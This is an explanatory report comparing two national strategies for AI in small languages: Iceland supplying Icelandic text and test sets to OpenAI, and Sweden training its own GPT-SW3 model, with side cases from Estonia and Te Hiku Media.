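# National language models or national data for foreign AI labs: the evidence on two strategies

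## The choices open to a government

Iceland and Sweden have taken different routes to artificial intelligence that works in their own languages. Iceland made over 4 billion words of Icelandic text available to OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, according to the Ministry of Culture and Business Affairs' *The Icelandic Approach* (2024). Sweden's national AI centre, AI Sweden, and its research partners trained their own model, GPT-SW3, from scratch. The paper *GPT-SW3* (Ekgren, Cuba Gyllensten and colleagues, 2023) calls it the first large native model for the North Germanic languages.

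Both countries were responding to the same weakness in large language models. These programs write by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text, and their skill in a language depends heavily on how much of that language they were trained on. Most training text comes from Western sources, and much of it is English. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than a hundred independent experts, cites a study in which models correctly answered 79% of questions about everyday culture in the United States and 12% of questions about Ethiopian culture.

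A government that wants better than this has to decide how much of the work to do itself. It can rely on a frontier lab, meaning a company such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google that trains the most capable general models. Or it can pay for a sovereign language model, which here means one that a state, or a body it funds or steers, trains or adapts and can run without a foreign supplier's permission. Others use the term more loosely. The *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026), on a model whose developers added Welsh to an existing one, requires only national oversight. *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* (Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues, 2026) treats sovereignty as a state's capacity to make its own decisions about AI, which is a matter of degree. The permission test is stricter than oversight and easier to apply. Under it, a model that a foreign company can lawfully switch off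 is not sovereign, even if it runs on a server inside the country.

### How developers make a model, and where national data enter

Developers begin by collecting text and splitting it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pre-training, the first and most expensive stage, the model predicts the next token in a stretch of text. The training program compares the prediction with the real token and slightly adjusts the model's weights, which are its internal numbers, to make the right token more likely. Repeating this over trillions of tokens takes weeks or months and, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which can continue almost any text but is a poor assistant.

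Post-training turns a pretrained model into an assistant. Developers show the model pairs of instructions and good responses, then train it on human preferences between rival answers. ArcticToday's *How Iceland is using GPT-4 to preserve its language* describes how OpenAI did this with Icelandic testers. GPT-4 generated four answers to a prompt, and the testers chose the best one and edited it into an ideal answer for further training. In the last stage, deployment, the company puts the model in a product with a chat window, filters and perhaps a search tool, and continues to update it.

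National data can enter this process as raw text, either during pre-training or in continued pre-training, which trains a finished model further on new text. The difficulty is that national languages supply little text by comparison with what large models use. Meta trained Llama 3 on more than 15 trillion tokens, and even at three tokens to a word, 4 billion words of Icelandic come to less than a thousandth of that. Developers can raise a small language's share by using its texts more than once, as Ekgren and colleagues did when they lifted Icelandic from about 1.6% of their collected data to 2.7% of the training mix. The benefit of reuse is limited, however. *Improving Estonian Language Capabilities in Open LLMs*, a talk by Sirts on an Estonian university project, lists "no reuse" among its lessons, meaning that varied texts help more than repeated ones.

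Example answers and ratings are used in post-training. These datasets are far smaller than text collections and cost more per word, since a competent speaker has to produce each one. They also more directly affect what users notice, such as tone, grammar and whether the model answers in the right language.

A government can also contribute test sets, which are questions with known answers. They don't improve a model by themselves, but a lab without Icelandic speakers has no other cheap way to find out that its model's Icelandic is bad. The Ministry of Culture and Business Affairs credits tests by the Icelandic software company Miðeind with guiding OpenAI's developers and confirming gradual improvement from one GPT release to the next. Tests become less useful once their questions appear in a model's training text, because a high score may then reflect little more than memorization.

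The last option is to supply national data when the model is used. In this method, called retrieval-augmented generation, the system searches a collection of documents for passages relevant to the user's question and gives them to the model to answer from. It doesn't change the model's weights, so it suits material that changes often, such as statutes and benefit rules, and the documents can stay in a government database. SkillsFuture Singapore, a public agency, uses a version of it to analyse 30,000 customer cases each quarter. Retrieval probably does little for a model that writes the country's language badly.

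None of the four kinds of data can change a model's vocabulary, the list of possible tokens that developers fix before pre-training starts. Developers have tended to build vocabularies around English, so common English fragments get entries of their own, while a word in a smaller language breaks into several pieces. The Ministry of Culture and Business Affairs notes that in the dominant designs computation grows roughly with the square of the text's length, so a sentence that splits into twice as many tokens needs about four times the computation. A country that provides its texts after the vocabulary is fixed can only press for a better one in the next model.

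### Four routes, from least control to most

*Using a foreign service* is the cheapest way to begin. A ministry or school pays for each token it sends and receives, and needs almost no hardware. It can write its own instructions to the model, attach its own documents and change supplier, but has to accept the vendor's other decisions. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a decision framework for governments, notes that the vendor may change its prices, alter the system's performance or suspend the service without warning, and that the big vendors tend to replace a model version within months to about a year. Paying for a private copy in an approved data centre keeps the version stable and citizens' data inside that centre, but the model still belongs to the vendor.

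Some labs will go further and localise a model, adapting it to one country's language, law and norms. OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) describes a pilot for students in Estonia that incorporates local curricula. Under the company's rules, localisation may affect ChatGPT's language or tone, but not the substance or balance of the facts. Where a country's law forces the company to leave something out, ChatGPT must tell the user. OpenAI also rules out any use of its models for persecution or mass surveillance. Many people would find these limits reassuring, particularly those who distrust their own government. But OpenAI can change the rules without the agreement of governments that rely on them.

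*Supplying data* means giving a foreign lab texts, test sets or human ratings so that its models improve in the country's language. Lu and colleagues leave it out of their list of routes. They mention foreign labs training on national data only as a danger of buying, but they are thinking of sensitive records, whereas Iceland offered text that it wanted the world to use. The route is attractive because foreign labs work on a much larger scale. Arvi Tavast, director of the Estonian Language Institute, said in ERR News' *EKI* that Meta's AI budget for the year, $60 billion, was almost three times Estonia's state budget. He also said that his institute and the ministry had spent years trying to persuade Meta to take Estonian data. A government can influence how well the model handles the language and which mistakes the lab notices, but the lab decides whether to use the material, how heavily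 to weight it, what the model will refuse to discuss and what access costs.

A government's benefit from giving data to a lab depends on whether the lab publishes its model weights. Tavast pointed out that if it does, Estonia can use the resulting model itself, whereas a closed developer would take the same texts and give no access to the model. He also thought that the major developers had probably already processed much more Estonian than his institute's collection holds. If he is right, the collection adds less than its size suggests, and its value lies in its quality and clear rights.

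*Adapting an open-weight model* starts from a model whose weights anyone can download, run and alter. The government, or a university or company on its behalf, continues the pre-training on national text, redoes the post-training and runs the result on its own machines. No one can take the downloaded weights back. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team of no more than three dozen engineers and scientists at the information company Thomson Reuters reworked Qwen3.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. On the team's own test of political neutrality, the score rose from 51.5% to 97.3%. A robustness score fell from 66.7% to 60.3%, and the score for work in several languages hardly moved, from 77.6% to 78.4%. The project is good evidence that adapting a model can change its values, but it is weak evidence about small languages because the team was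 training for law, tax and journalism.

Anyone who adapts an existing model has to accept the original developer's vocabulary and design, and usually cannot inspect the training data. *Jupiter-N Technical Report* gives that as a reason to start from one of the rarer fully open models, whose developers publish the data as well as the weights. Chen and colleagues argue that dependence on the first model fades after a few generations of retraining. That may be too optimistic, because they cite work in which some properties from pre-training resisted later change. A country that wants to keep up with the frontier will also need a newer model to start from every year or so, which requires foreign developers to keep releasing them for free. *Typhoon-S* (2026), on a Thai model, reports that locally adapted models often know their region well but lag behind the leading models in following instructions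 and using software tools.

*Training from scratch* gives a government a say in every decision, including which texts to use and with whose consent, how the vocabulary handles the national language, what the model will output and when to release it. Switzerland chose this for its Apertus model, partly to show that a public body could respect the rights of data owners, and partly because it had just opened a publicly funded supercomputer with 11,000 suitable chips. Training took about 6 million chip-hours. Few small countries have such a machine, enough text or enough people with experience of training models. A country that trains its own model also still depends on chips from abroad. Meinhardt and colleagues report that American export controls delayed Kazakhstan's purchase of its first supercomputer.

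A more expensive option does not always give a government more control. A government can spend public money for years on collecting data for foreign labs and still have less control than a small team has over an open-weight model it runs on rented machines. The ranking of the options also changes over time. Singapore trained the first version of its SEA-LION model from scratch, in part because the licence on Meta's first Llama model ruled out commercial use. When better open models appeared under looser licences, the same team switched to adapting them.

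Countries also combine the routes. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, calls this "partial sovereignty" and finds it in India, Singapore and France, which all combine domestic models with foreign chips or cloud services. Iceland does something similar with data. Miðeind, which worked with OpenAI on Icelandic, is also a partner in TrustLLM, a €7 million European project to build a model for the Germanic languages.

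### Open publication and the handover to one company

Labs often obtain national text without a deal, though news reports tend to describe any such transfer as one. Iceland published the output of its language technology programme under licences (CC BY, Apache and MIT) that let any company use it free of charge, including for commercial purposes. Open publication serves domestic builders, European projects and American labs alike. Swedish developers, for example, trained GPT-SW3 partly on an openly available Icelandic corpus. But publishing openly also gives up the government's leverage, because it can't withhold files that a company can already download.

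A government can instead give data to a single company under an agreement. The company gets material that others do not have, and the government can ask for something in return, such as payment, a report on how the lab used the data, early access, or a promise to keep supporting the language. Preference ratings tend to suit this arrangement because ratings of GPT-4's answers are most useful to GPT-4's owner.

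Estonia's case shows that the two can be hard to tell apart. ERR News' *Estonia gives Meta access to 4 billion words* reported the ministry's announcement that Meta was the second model developer to receive access to the national corpus, which the ministry also called open data. Tavast said that Meta had no privileged position, that the terms were the same for everyone, and that the state had no mechanism for selling the data even if it wanted to. Slides by Uiboaed and Aedmaa, in *Advancing Language Resources*, list Meta and the French company Mistral as partners alongside Estonian universities and two European model projects.

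Copyright limits both forms, because a state can give away only what it has the right to give. A corpus mixes public documents with newspapers, forum comments and novels, and each text is subject to its own restrictions. In ERR News' *Ministers rule out giving Estonian content to AI companies for free*, Andres Jõesaar, media adviser at the Ministry of Culture, accepted that one might consider sharing words or a corpus of the language, but said that articles, books and films were "quite another" matter.

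### What the evidence has to settle

The choice between these routes depends on four criteria. Quality is whether the model understands the language, writes it correctly and can do useful work in it. Cultural fit is whether its answers draw on the right facts, laws and customs, which a model can get wrong even when its grammar is fluent. The Icelandic ministry gives the example of who discovered America: a model might well answer Leifur Eiríksson in Icelandic and Christopher Columbus in English. Choosing the answer by language works for Icelandic, which is the language of one country, but fails for Spanish or Arabic, which are shared by many. Control over behaviour is who decides, and can later change, what the model refuses and how it treats contested subjects. Dependence is what the country would lose if a supplier raised its price, retired the model or withdrew.

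Reports on single countries describe what a government did and what it received. The people who ran or paid for the project often write these reports, which seldom compare the results with what the lab would have achieved without the government's help. Training experiments can provide that comparison, because researchers test the same model before and after adding national text. The experiments offer evidence on quality and, to some extent, on cultural fit. But academic teams mostly use small models, and the gains may be smaller in a frontier model that already handles the language fairly well.

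Benchmarks that ask national and foreign models the same questions are the most direct evidence on quality, but also the easiest to over-interpret. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns of an "evaluation gap", in which systems do well on tests and worse in real use, and for many languages good tests are only now appearing. Ekgren and colleagues had no suitable tests for the Nordic languages, so they instead measured how well their model predicted unseen text. Surveys that compare a model's answers with those of a country's people give evidence on cultural fit, and audits that question it on forbidden subjects give evidence on control. Both can reveal a slant, but not whether anyone intended it.

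Records of restricted access are the best available evidence on dependence. They show that suppliers, or the governments behind them, sometimes cut customers off, but there are too few cases to judge the risk to any one country well. Cost estimates need the most careful reading because they cover different expenses. Chen and colleagues put the final training run of their large model at under $450,000 and its whole development at about $40 million. Most of the difference went on research, experiments and infrastructure that the company expects to use again.

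## How Iceland supplied its language data to OpenAI

Iceland was collecting text for use by computers years before OpenAI had a chatbot. About 350,000 people speak Icelandic, and the Ministry of Culture and Business Affairs saw threats to the language from children's immersion in English through games and digital media, the growth of tourism, and new devices that worked mainly in English. Companies had little reason to respond, because such a small market rarely repays the cost of developing a speech recogniser or a grammar checker. In 2014 parliament voted unanimously to act. In June 2017 the government published a plan for a language technology programme, which ended in 2023.

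### A programme planned before chatbots

The state paid the whole cost of the programme's core projects and refunded half of companies' eligible costs for developing products that used Icelandic language technology. The ministry's account of the OpenAI collaboration gives no total for 2019–2023, but the plans for the next phase indicate the scale. In Iceland's Ministry of Culture and Business Affairs' *Language Technology Programme for Icelandic 2024-2026* (2024), a steering group proposed at least 285 million krónur a year, or about $2 million. At least 100 million would pay for core projects, 60 million for grants to organisations that put the tools to use, and 40 million for maintenance. The remaining 85 million or more would cover management, advice and promotion, including approaches to foreign technology companies.

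Almannarómur, a private non-profit, awarded the contracts on the ministry's behalf. A consortium of universities, institutes and companies did the work, and three foreign experts reviewed its progress reports before any money was due. The consortium produced a large collection of Icelandic texts, a set of matched Icelandic and English texts, voice recordings, a spelling and grammar checker, speech recognition, synthetic voices and a translation engine. The programme, whose patron was the president, also asked the public to donate recordings of their speech through a website and collected thousands of hours.

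The steering group admitted in 2024 that large language models had become far more important than the original programme assumed. A general chatbot now does much of what the programme's checker and translation engine were meant to do, but the text collections could be used directly in the new models. The Ministry of Culture and Business Affairs says that the datasets proved durable and gave Icelandic a head start over languages with a similar number of speakers. The head start is hard to verify, but the claim about durability seems right, and it matters to any government deciding what to fund first.

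### The compromise with the Writers' Union

Books were harder to obtain than other kinds of text. Little Icelandic text exists in digital form, and literature is a small fraction of that. Authors and publishers feared that copies would reduce their sales and that a model trained on their work could imitate their style.

The programme's organisers negotiated a compromise with the Writers' Union of Iceland. Authors contribute their manuscripts, and the compilers cut each one into fragments of about 500 words and add them to the collection in random order. The compilers leave out the author's name by default.

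An 80,000-word novel, for example, becomes about 160 fragments with no record of their order. A model trained on them can still learn vocabulary, word endings, idiom and how a page flows, but not how the chapters fit together, so it can't reproduce the whole book. It also can't link a style to a particular novelist, which makes it harder for a user to get a story in that novelist's style.

The protection isn't complete. A model can memorise a 500-word passage if the passage appears often enough in its training data, and such repetition is more likely when developers reuse a small language's texts. A lab may also have the same novel from another source, with the chapters in order and the author named. The compromise dealt with copying and imitation but apparently not with payment, since the ministry mentions no fee for the authors.

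Cutting up the books also means that a model learns less from them about how to sustain a story or an argument over many pages, which matters because good long prose is scarce in Icelandic. The compromise still looks sensible, because the alternative was probably to have far fewer books. It is also easy to copy, since it needs only a willing writers' organisation and a simple program.

### From the May 2022 delegation to GPT-4 Turbo

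In May 2022 Iceland's president, Guðni Th. Jóhannesson, and the minister of culture and business affairs led a delegation to the United States to show technology companies what the programme had built and how easily they could add Icelandic to their products. Jóhanna Vigdís Guðmundsdóttir, the head of Almannarómur, explained in OpenAI's *Government of Iceland* that the delegation went because gathering data and building software locally was not enough. Icelandic also had to get into the software people use every day.

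Over several years, Icelandic representatives made their case to Microsoft, Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta. They reached many of these companies, but Iceland's Ministry of Culture and Business Affairs reports mixed results, with Icelandic prominent in some products and absent from others. The meeting with OpenAI went furthest, so Iceland's well-known success is the best result of a series of attempts, all offering the same material on the same free terms. A government that copies Iceland's preparation may still find no lab interested, as Estonia did for years with Meta.

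OpenAI worked with the software company Miðeind, which had already tried to improve an earlier model, GPT-3. Miðeind had fine-tuned it, which means training the finished model further, on 300,000 examples in Icelandic. Vilhjálmur Þorsteinsson, Miðeind's chief executive, said the ability to produce correct Icelandic "just wasn't there".

For GPT-4 he assembled 40 volunteers to choose among the model's answers and correct them, partly to find out how much work a small language needs. OpenAI states that the method gives results with as few as 100 examples, which would put it within reach of almost any language community. But the company doesn't define "results", and GPT-4 still made many mistakes after one round. When asked whether Icelandic babies nap outdoors in prams, it correctly said that they do, but it put the words for "fresh" and "clean" in the wrong gender for the noun "wind".

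Iceland then supplied raw text, and its two official accounts name different models as having used it. The steering group wrote that a specially selected Icelandic dataset went into "Chat GPT-4" at its launch in November 2023. But GPT-4 had come out that March, and the model OpenAI launched in November was GPT-4 Turbo, the one named in the account from the Ministry of Culture and Business Affairs. By September 2024 OpenAI had access to more than 4 billion words, and according to the ministry the company had used the same high-quality data in every model since GPT-4 Turbo.

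Iceland supplied test sets along with the text. The ministry advises other countries to machine-translate some tests from English, have people correct them, and write others specifically for the language. Miðeind's tests include questions about Icelandic history and culture. The ministry adds that a useful test must be hard enough to reveal the model's weaknesses.

### 4 billion words as a share of the training text

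OpenAI doesn't publish the size of its training sets, so the 15 trillion tokens that Meta used for Llama 3 have to stand in for it. The number of tokens in an Icelandic word is also uncertain, because it depends on the model's vocabulary. Assuming two tokens to a word, the calculation is:

4 billion words × 2 tokens = 8 billion tokens

8 billion ÷ 15 trillion ≈ 0.05%

At 1.5 tokens per word, Icelandic's share of the training mix is 0.04%. It would reach 0.1% only if the average Icelandic word were split into almost four tokens. At two tokens per word, a lab would have to train on every Icelandic text about 19 times to raise the share to 1%.

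The data's benefit depends more on how much good Icelandic the model had already seen than on the data's share of all training text, because a model learns Icelandic grammar mainly from Icelandic. Labs collect most of their text from the web, and the ministry warns that web text in small languages tends to be worse than in large ones and needs heavy filtering. Filtering it well takes people who know the language. Four billion clean words might double or triple the usable Icelandic in a training set while hardly changing its total size.

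The collections were open to anyone, so OpenAI may have trained on parts of them before the president's delegation arrived. Nobody outside the company can say how much the 4 billion words added without knowing what Icelandic text was already in GPT-4's training data.

### What Iceland gained, and what it got in return

The steering group reported better Icelandic grammar in OpenAI's models, but saw the most progress in their ability to understand Icelandic and translate it into English. It said their written Icelandic had improved steadily since. A model that reads Icelandic well but writes it less well is useful to tourists and to the 18% of the population who speak Icelandic as a second language, but it does less for the programme's purpose because it gives Icelanders less reason to keep writing in their own language.

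Miðeind also drew OpenAI's attention to problems with the vocabulary, including poor handling of rare letters and the large number of tokens needed for Icelandic text. The ministry says the resulting exchange with OpenAI's developers helped improve support for many languages in later models, above all GPT-4o, which had a larger and more multilingual vocabulary. A better vocabulary saves money for customers who build products on the model, because they pay by the token. Iceland can't have been the only reason for the change, since OpenAI had customers all over the world with the same complaint and would have had good commercial reasons to change its vocabulary anyway.

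Neither the ministry nor OpenAI describes any contract terms, such as payment, a discount, a guaranteed period of support or a right to inspect how OpenAI used the data. OpenAI worked with Miðeind, a private company, so any contract may be between the two firms and not involve the state. The documented benefits for Iceland are better models, attention from OpenAI's developers, and some knowledge of how much data a small language needs and what kind.

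Even that knowledge seems to have been limited. Iceland had worked with a leading lab for two years, but in the same paper the ministry still asks AI developers for basic information that would help it choose which data to collect. It asks them to publish the type, format, mix and amount of data that would contribute meaningfully to a model, document how they filter text, and routinely report scores in small languages.

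Iceland gained little control over how the models behave. The ministry was preparing a public campaign to identify bias and toxic language in Icelandic text, because it believed technology companies should not make such decisions alone. A lab could use the results to learn what Icelanders find offensive, but OpenAI can ignore them. Iceland also depends on OpenAI about as much as a country that gave nothing, except that it still has the texts and can offer them to OpenAI's competitors. The steering group hoped for a similar collaboration with Google. In the month GPT-4 Turbo came out, the University of Iceland and Miðeind won European funding for their part in TrustLLM.

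### Why better Icelandic does not prove that the data helped

OpenAI gives an example in which someone asked three of its models, in Icelandic, what Donald Duck is called in Iceland. GPT-3 made up a name that means "Donaldi the Fool", ChatGPT answered that the name was the same as in English, and GPT-4 gave the right answer, Andrés Önd. OpenAI's account first describes GPT-4 as much better at Icelandic than GPT-3.5, then turns to the volunteers Þorsteinsson recruited to deal with the remaining errors. If the events happened in that order, a large improvement came from OpenAI's general progress before Iceland had contributed directly.

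Miðeind's experience suggests the same. GPT-3 didn't produce correct Icelandic even after training on the company's 300,000 examples, while OpenAI says that 100 are enough to produce results in GPT-4. The training method had also changed, so the difference may not be due to the newer model alone. But Þorsteinsson gave much of the credit to the newer models, saying that his team could now "jump directly to the general capabilities of the large models" without the labour and data that each task used to need.

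Later releases have the same problem. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI changed the vocabulary, and surely much of the training data and post-training too. Any of these changes could have improved the model's Icelandic. Miðeind's tests recorded the improvement but don't show what caused it.

The surest way to check whether Iceland's data improved OpenAI's models would be to train a model with and without the Icelandic text, which only OpenAI could do with its own models. Anyone with access to the models could do a rougher check by measuring how much their Icelandic improved from one release to the next and comparing that with a language of similar size whose government had supplied nothing, such as Luxembourgish. If Icelandic improved much more, Iceland's data would be a likely reason. Neither the ministry's papers nor OpenAI's account includes such a comparison.

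All of these accounts come from interested parties. The ministry wrote its paper on the collaboration with Miðeind and Almannarómur, and OpenAI published its account as a customer story.

The data probably did help. More good text in a language generally makes a model better at it, and if OpenAI did keep using the collection in successive models, its developers presumably found it worth including. But the Icelandic evidence can't show how much the data helped, which another government would need to know to decide whether to spend several years and millions of dollars on a similar collection.

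### Iceland's debate in 2026

In 2024 the steering group noted that its stakeholders were already divided over building Icelandic tools from scratch when adapting foreign technology might be cheaper and more effective. It recommended a study of a national institute for AI and language technology, similar to Denmark's Alexandra Institute and AI Sweden. The Danish institute gets about a third of its money each from the state, European grants and industry. AI Sweden gets half from a state agency and half from around 120 companies and universities.

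The government took up part of this idea in its action plan for 2025–2027, *Aðgerðaáætlun um gervigreind* (Stjórnarráð Íslands, 2025). The plan provides for a central institution for AI and language technology and emphasises using Icelandic data to develop language models and domestic products. In the foreword, the minister argues that a small country has the advantage of short lines of communication and can move fast.

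In November 2025 Anthropic, a second American lab and the maker of the Claude models, announced a pilot with the Icelandic education ministry to give teachers access to its AI. Birgisdóttir (2026), in *Er Ísland að undirbúa nemendur fyrir framtíðina?* ("Is Iceland preparing students for the future?"), described Iceland's project to give a group of teachers AI for use in teaching as among the first of its kind in the world. The pilot lets Iceland try a foreign service at low risk and spreads its reliance over more than one supplier, although OpenAI and Anthropic are both American and would be subject to the same export rules.

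In June 2026 Haukur Arnþórsson argued for a change of course in *Opinber gögn eru þjóðarauðlind*, an article on the news site Vísir. In the headline he called public data a national resource and said that the state must create its own language model (Arnþórsson, 2026). He presented this as a decision that would affect Icelandic society for decades.

His argument comes too late for the language programme's collections, which are already public. It is stronger for data the state hasn't published, such as administrative records, court documents and health data. Iceland might reasonably want a model that could work with those without sending them abroad. But it could do this by adapting an open-weight model to Icelandic and running it on Icelandic machines, which would cost much less than building a model from scratch.

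The government set up its own inquiry a few weeks later. Davíðsdóttir's *Starfshópur um gervigreind tekinn til starfa* (2026) reported on 9 July that a working group on the government's approach to AI, proposed by the prime minister and the minister of culture, innovation and higher education, had begun work. By 10 October the group had produced a report with 69 proposals on schools, language technology, data, copyright and the public sector, according to Iceland Review's *Iceland AI Report Sets Out 69 Proposals for Schools, Language and Government* (2026). All Things Nordic's *Iceland’s AI Plan Puts Language and Public Services at the Centre* (2026) reports ten policy areas.

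The report's title translates as "AI for Good: Iceland as a model in using AI for the good of the whole of society". *Gervigreind, til góðs?* (Magnússon, 2026) quotes its aim, which is for AI to improve quality of life, services and productivity "in Icelandic and on our own terms". Both sides of the argument could accept that wording. A supporter of the OpenAI collaboration would say that it put Icelandic into the product people already use, and Arnþórsson could reply that a country doesn't set its own terms for a model it doesn't own.

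Olesen (2026) argued in *Er gervigreind til góðs eða bara á blaði?* ("Is AI for good or just on paper?") that the quality of the report's proposals mattered less than whether anyone would get the responsibility, funding and authority to carry them out. Iceland's earlier experience supports him. Its language programme produced its collections because the government fully funded the core work and made one organisation responsible for the contracts.

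### Estonia gave its texts too, and Te Hiku Media refused

In early 2025 Estonia opened its national corpus to Meta, much as Iceland had supplied data to OpenAI, but the Estonian government met more resistance at home. ERR News reported that Liisa Pakosta, the minister of justice and digital affairs, believed the survival of Estonian depended on such deals and on giving data away for free. Andres Jõesaar, the Ministry of Culture's media adviser, replied that it depended on Estonia's own ability to develop language models. The culture minister, Heidy Purga, raised copyright and licensing issues and added that Meta did business in Estonia without paying taxes there, ERR News reported.

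Publishers objected as well. *Open data of the Estonian language and META*, a letter to Pakosta from the trade association News Media Europe, asked her to reconsider the decision, or at least suspend it until she had reached an agreement with rightsholders, including news publishers. Iceland had reached a compromise with its writers while it was still building its collection, but it covers book manuscripts, and the Icelandic ministry describes no similar agreement with newspapers. Shuffled fragments might not satisfy a newspaper anyway, since a whole news story often fits into 500 words.

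The Estonian Language Institute has kept collecting despite the dispute. Slides by Uiboaed and Aedmaa put its collection at 8.03 billion words, against a target of 15 billion. Kadri Vare, who heads the institute's language technology department, sees legal uncertainty as the main obstacle. In *The digital rescue operation of the Estonian language*, Vare calls for a law that treats AI training separately from AI use and protects rightsholders while allowing research.

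The institute also tests models on their Estonian, their knowledge of Estonian culture and their resistance to propaganda. It finds their quality uneven, with cheaper models often worse, according to the Estonian government's *Estonia to become first country to create digital identities for AI agents*. It therefore concludes that Estonia must supply good data for both pre-training and post-training. The same data can serve local developers and foreign labs, though Arvi Tavast, the institute's director, told ERR News that it would prefer to support the local ones.

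Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, took the opposite course. It collected recordings of Māori speech and used them to build a speech-to-text program. Gazibara reports in *Big Tech threatens Maori language rights* that large technology companies then tried to buy the rights to the data, and Te Hiku refused. Peter-Lucas Jones, one of its leaders, told her that the people who had once suppressed the language now wanted "to sell our language back to us as a service".

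Te Hiku objects to who profits from language data and who decides how it is used. Jones told the ITU, the UN telecommunications agency, that "data is the new land", and that controlling it mattered to his people because they had already lost land and language. When an American translation company asked Māori speakers and academics for voice recordings, Te Hiku's team regarded the request as theft of indigenous data.

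The refusal rests on the Māori principle of kaitiakitanga, or guardianship, which *Te Reo Irirangi o Te Hiku o Te Ika*, a journal article on the broadcaster, links to Māori self-determination and control of data. Guardians look after something for a community and aren't free to sell it as an owner would be. Te Hiku has based a licence on this principle. The Spinoff's *Reclaiming the future* describes an archive of around 1,000 hours of Māori speech, some of it recorded more than 30 years ago, whose contributors consented to its use and keep ownership. The licence forbids using tools built from the archive for discrimination or surveillance. Kukutai (2024) notes that similar licences cover Te Hiku's apps and the interface that lets other software use its speech tools.

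Not everyone accepts Te Hiku as a neutral guardian. Taiuru, a Māori commentator, praised its work but pointed to a conflict of interest when it spoke out against the translation company Lionbridge. Te Hiku makes its own language tools, so it has something to gain when a rival can't get recordings. Iceland's government faces less of this problem because it is elected and Icelandic is the country's national language. Māori speakers are a minority in a state that once suppressed their language, so they have more reason to ask who is entitled to give it away.

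Te Hiku could also refuse more easily because it wanted to build a speech recogniser for one language, which a small organisation can make from its own recordings. A general assistant that writes essays and computer code in Māori would need far more text than exists in the language, so it would have to start from someone else's model. But refusing to supply data doesn't keep Māori out of foreign models, since labs can still collect what is on the web.

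A community also has less room to change its mind once it has released its data under open licences. Icelanders donated thousands of hours of speech, and the programme's open licences let any company build those recordings into a commercial product without further permission. Te Hiku can still open its archive later, to one company or to all, and set conditions.

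## How Sweden trained its own model

Sweden's researchers faced a similar shortage of text to Iceland's, but they collected what they could find and trained their own model, GPT-SW3. AI Sweden led the work with RISE, a state-owned research institute, and WASP, a research programme funded by the Knut and Alice Wallenberg Foundation. Vinnova, the state innovation agency, contributed several grants. Development ended in November 2023, and AI Sweden has since turned to adapting other developers' models.

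### From a Swedish model to a Nordic family

The first GPT-SW3 was trained only on Swedish. It had 3.5 billion parameters, a rough measure of a model's size. Ekgren, Cuba Gyllensten and colleagues (2022), in *Lessons Learned from GPT-SW3*, describe training it on 100 GB of text in two and a half days with about a quarter of Berzelius, a supercomputer at Linköping University that was then the fastest in Sweden.

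The team had no standard Swedish tests, so it tried the model out by hand. When GPT-SW3 was given the opening of the king's 2018 Christmas speech, it finished the speech and added an instruction to applaud. It was less reliable at translation. When it was asked to translate a sentence about cold Nordic winters without any examples, it wrote "The winter is warm in the winters."

Training from scratch made sense in 2022 because the developers of the largest models had published hardly any of them. The team applied for time on Berzelius to train models of 20, 40 and 175 billion parameters, according to *Language models for Swedish in collaboration with AI Sweden and RISE*, a project record from NSC, which runs the machine. The biggest would have matched GPT-3 in size, but the largest model AI Sweden released had 40 billion parameters.

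The new family of models also covered Norwegian, Danish, Icelandic and English, as well as computer code. Including neighbouring languages gave the researchers far more text than Swedish alone, and they expected the mixture to improve the models in all of them.

### What went into the training data

The team gathered 1.5 terabytes of text and discarded about a fifth of it as duplicated or poor. English was still the largest part of what remained, so the researchers repeated some Nordic texts and dropped some English ones. Ekgren and colleagues give the shares before and after this reweighting:

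| Language | Share of cleaned text | Share of training mix |
|---|---|---|
| Swedish | 26.0% | 35.3% |
| English | 40.2% | 23.4% |
| Norwegian | 11.6% | 17.3% |
| Danish | 10.8% | 14.8% |
| Icelandic | 1.6% | 2.7% |
| Code | 9.5% | 6.5% |

The mix totaled about 320 billion tokens, roughly 113 billion of them Swedish. The Swedish text amounted to less than 1% of the tokens Meta later used for Llama 3.

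Much of the Swedish text was also of modest quality. According to *The Nordic Pile* (Öhman, Verlinden and colleagues, 2023), 60% of it came from web crawls and 21% from forums and other conversations. The collection held 94 GB of English books but little more than 1 GB of Swedish ones. AI Sweden's datasheet for the model describes the data as probably quite representative of Swedish internet discussion and the public sector, but not necessarily of the whole population.

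To comply with GDPR, the EU's data protection law, the researchers left out sources likely to contain large amounts of personal information. They also concluded that they could not legally share the finished dataset. Öhman and colleagues wrote that they were unhappy about this, and published their cleaning methods so that others could at least repeat the work. Iceland's collections, by contrast, are openly licensed.

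### Vocabulary, training and translated instructions

Training from scratch let the team design the model's vocabulary. They chose 64,000 entries, twice as many as Meta's first Llama model had, mainly to improve performance in smaller languages such as Icelandic.

The researchers trained the smallest models first, which let them find and fix an error before paying to train the large ones. The early models kept jumping between subjects because a data-preparation program had failed to mark where one document ended and the next began.

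Ekgren and colleagues estimate the total computation at roughly 560,000 chip-hours, which they think is probably too high. Even that figure is less than a tenth of what Switzerland later used for Apertus. GPT-SW3 therefore shows what a small research team could do with part of a national machine, but it is weak evidence of what a well-funded national programme could achieve.

Post-training was the least Swedish part of the project. The team took public collections of example instructions and answers, mostly in English, and used GPT-SW3 to translate two of them into Nordic languages, so the assistant was also trained on any translation mistakes. The team compiled only one set specially, from FASS, the Swedish guide to medicines. It never trained a version of the 40-billion-parameter model, the strongest in the family, to follow instructions. Iceland's 40 volunteers, by contrast, corrected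 GPT-4's answers in Icelandic.

### The builders' case for a native model

The developers asked in their paper why anyone should build a Nordic model when the dominant ones already handled these languages in a "reasonable (and often even superior) way". Their main reason was that Nordic researchers had no native-language model whose weights they could download and study. They also wanted to make informed choices about which texts represent the region, be open about how the model was made, and counter a few companies' control of the technology. Sweden's low-carbon electricity was a further advantage. They estimated that all the training produced about as much carbon dioxide as making one electric-car battery.

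They weighed this against the difficulty of finding enough varied text, the legal uncertainty around personal data and copyright, and the lack of good tests. Computing time was also a problem, because cloud services are expensive and access to national supercomputers is rationed in ways that don't suit long training runs. They said limited funding had constrained the work too.

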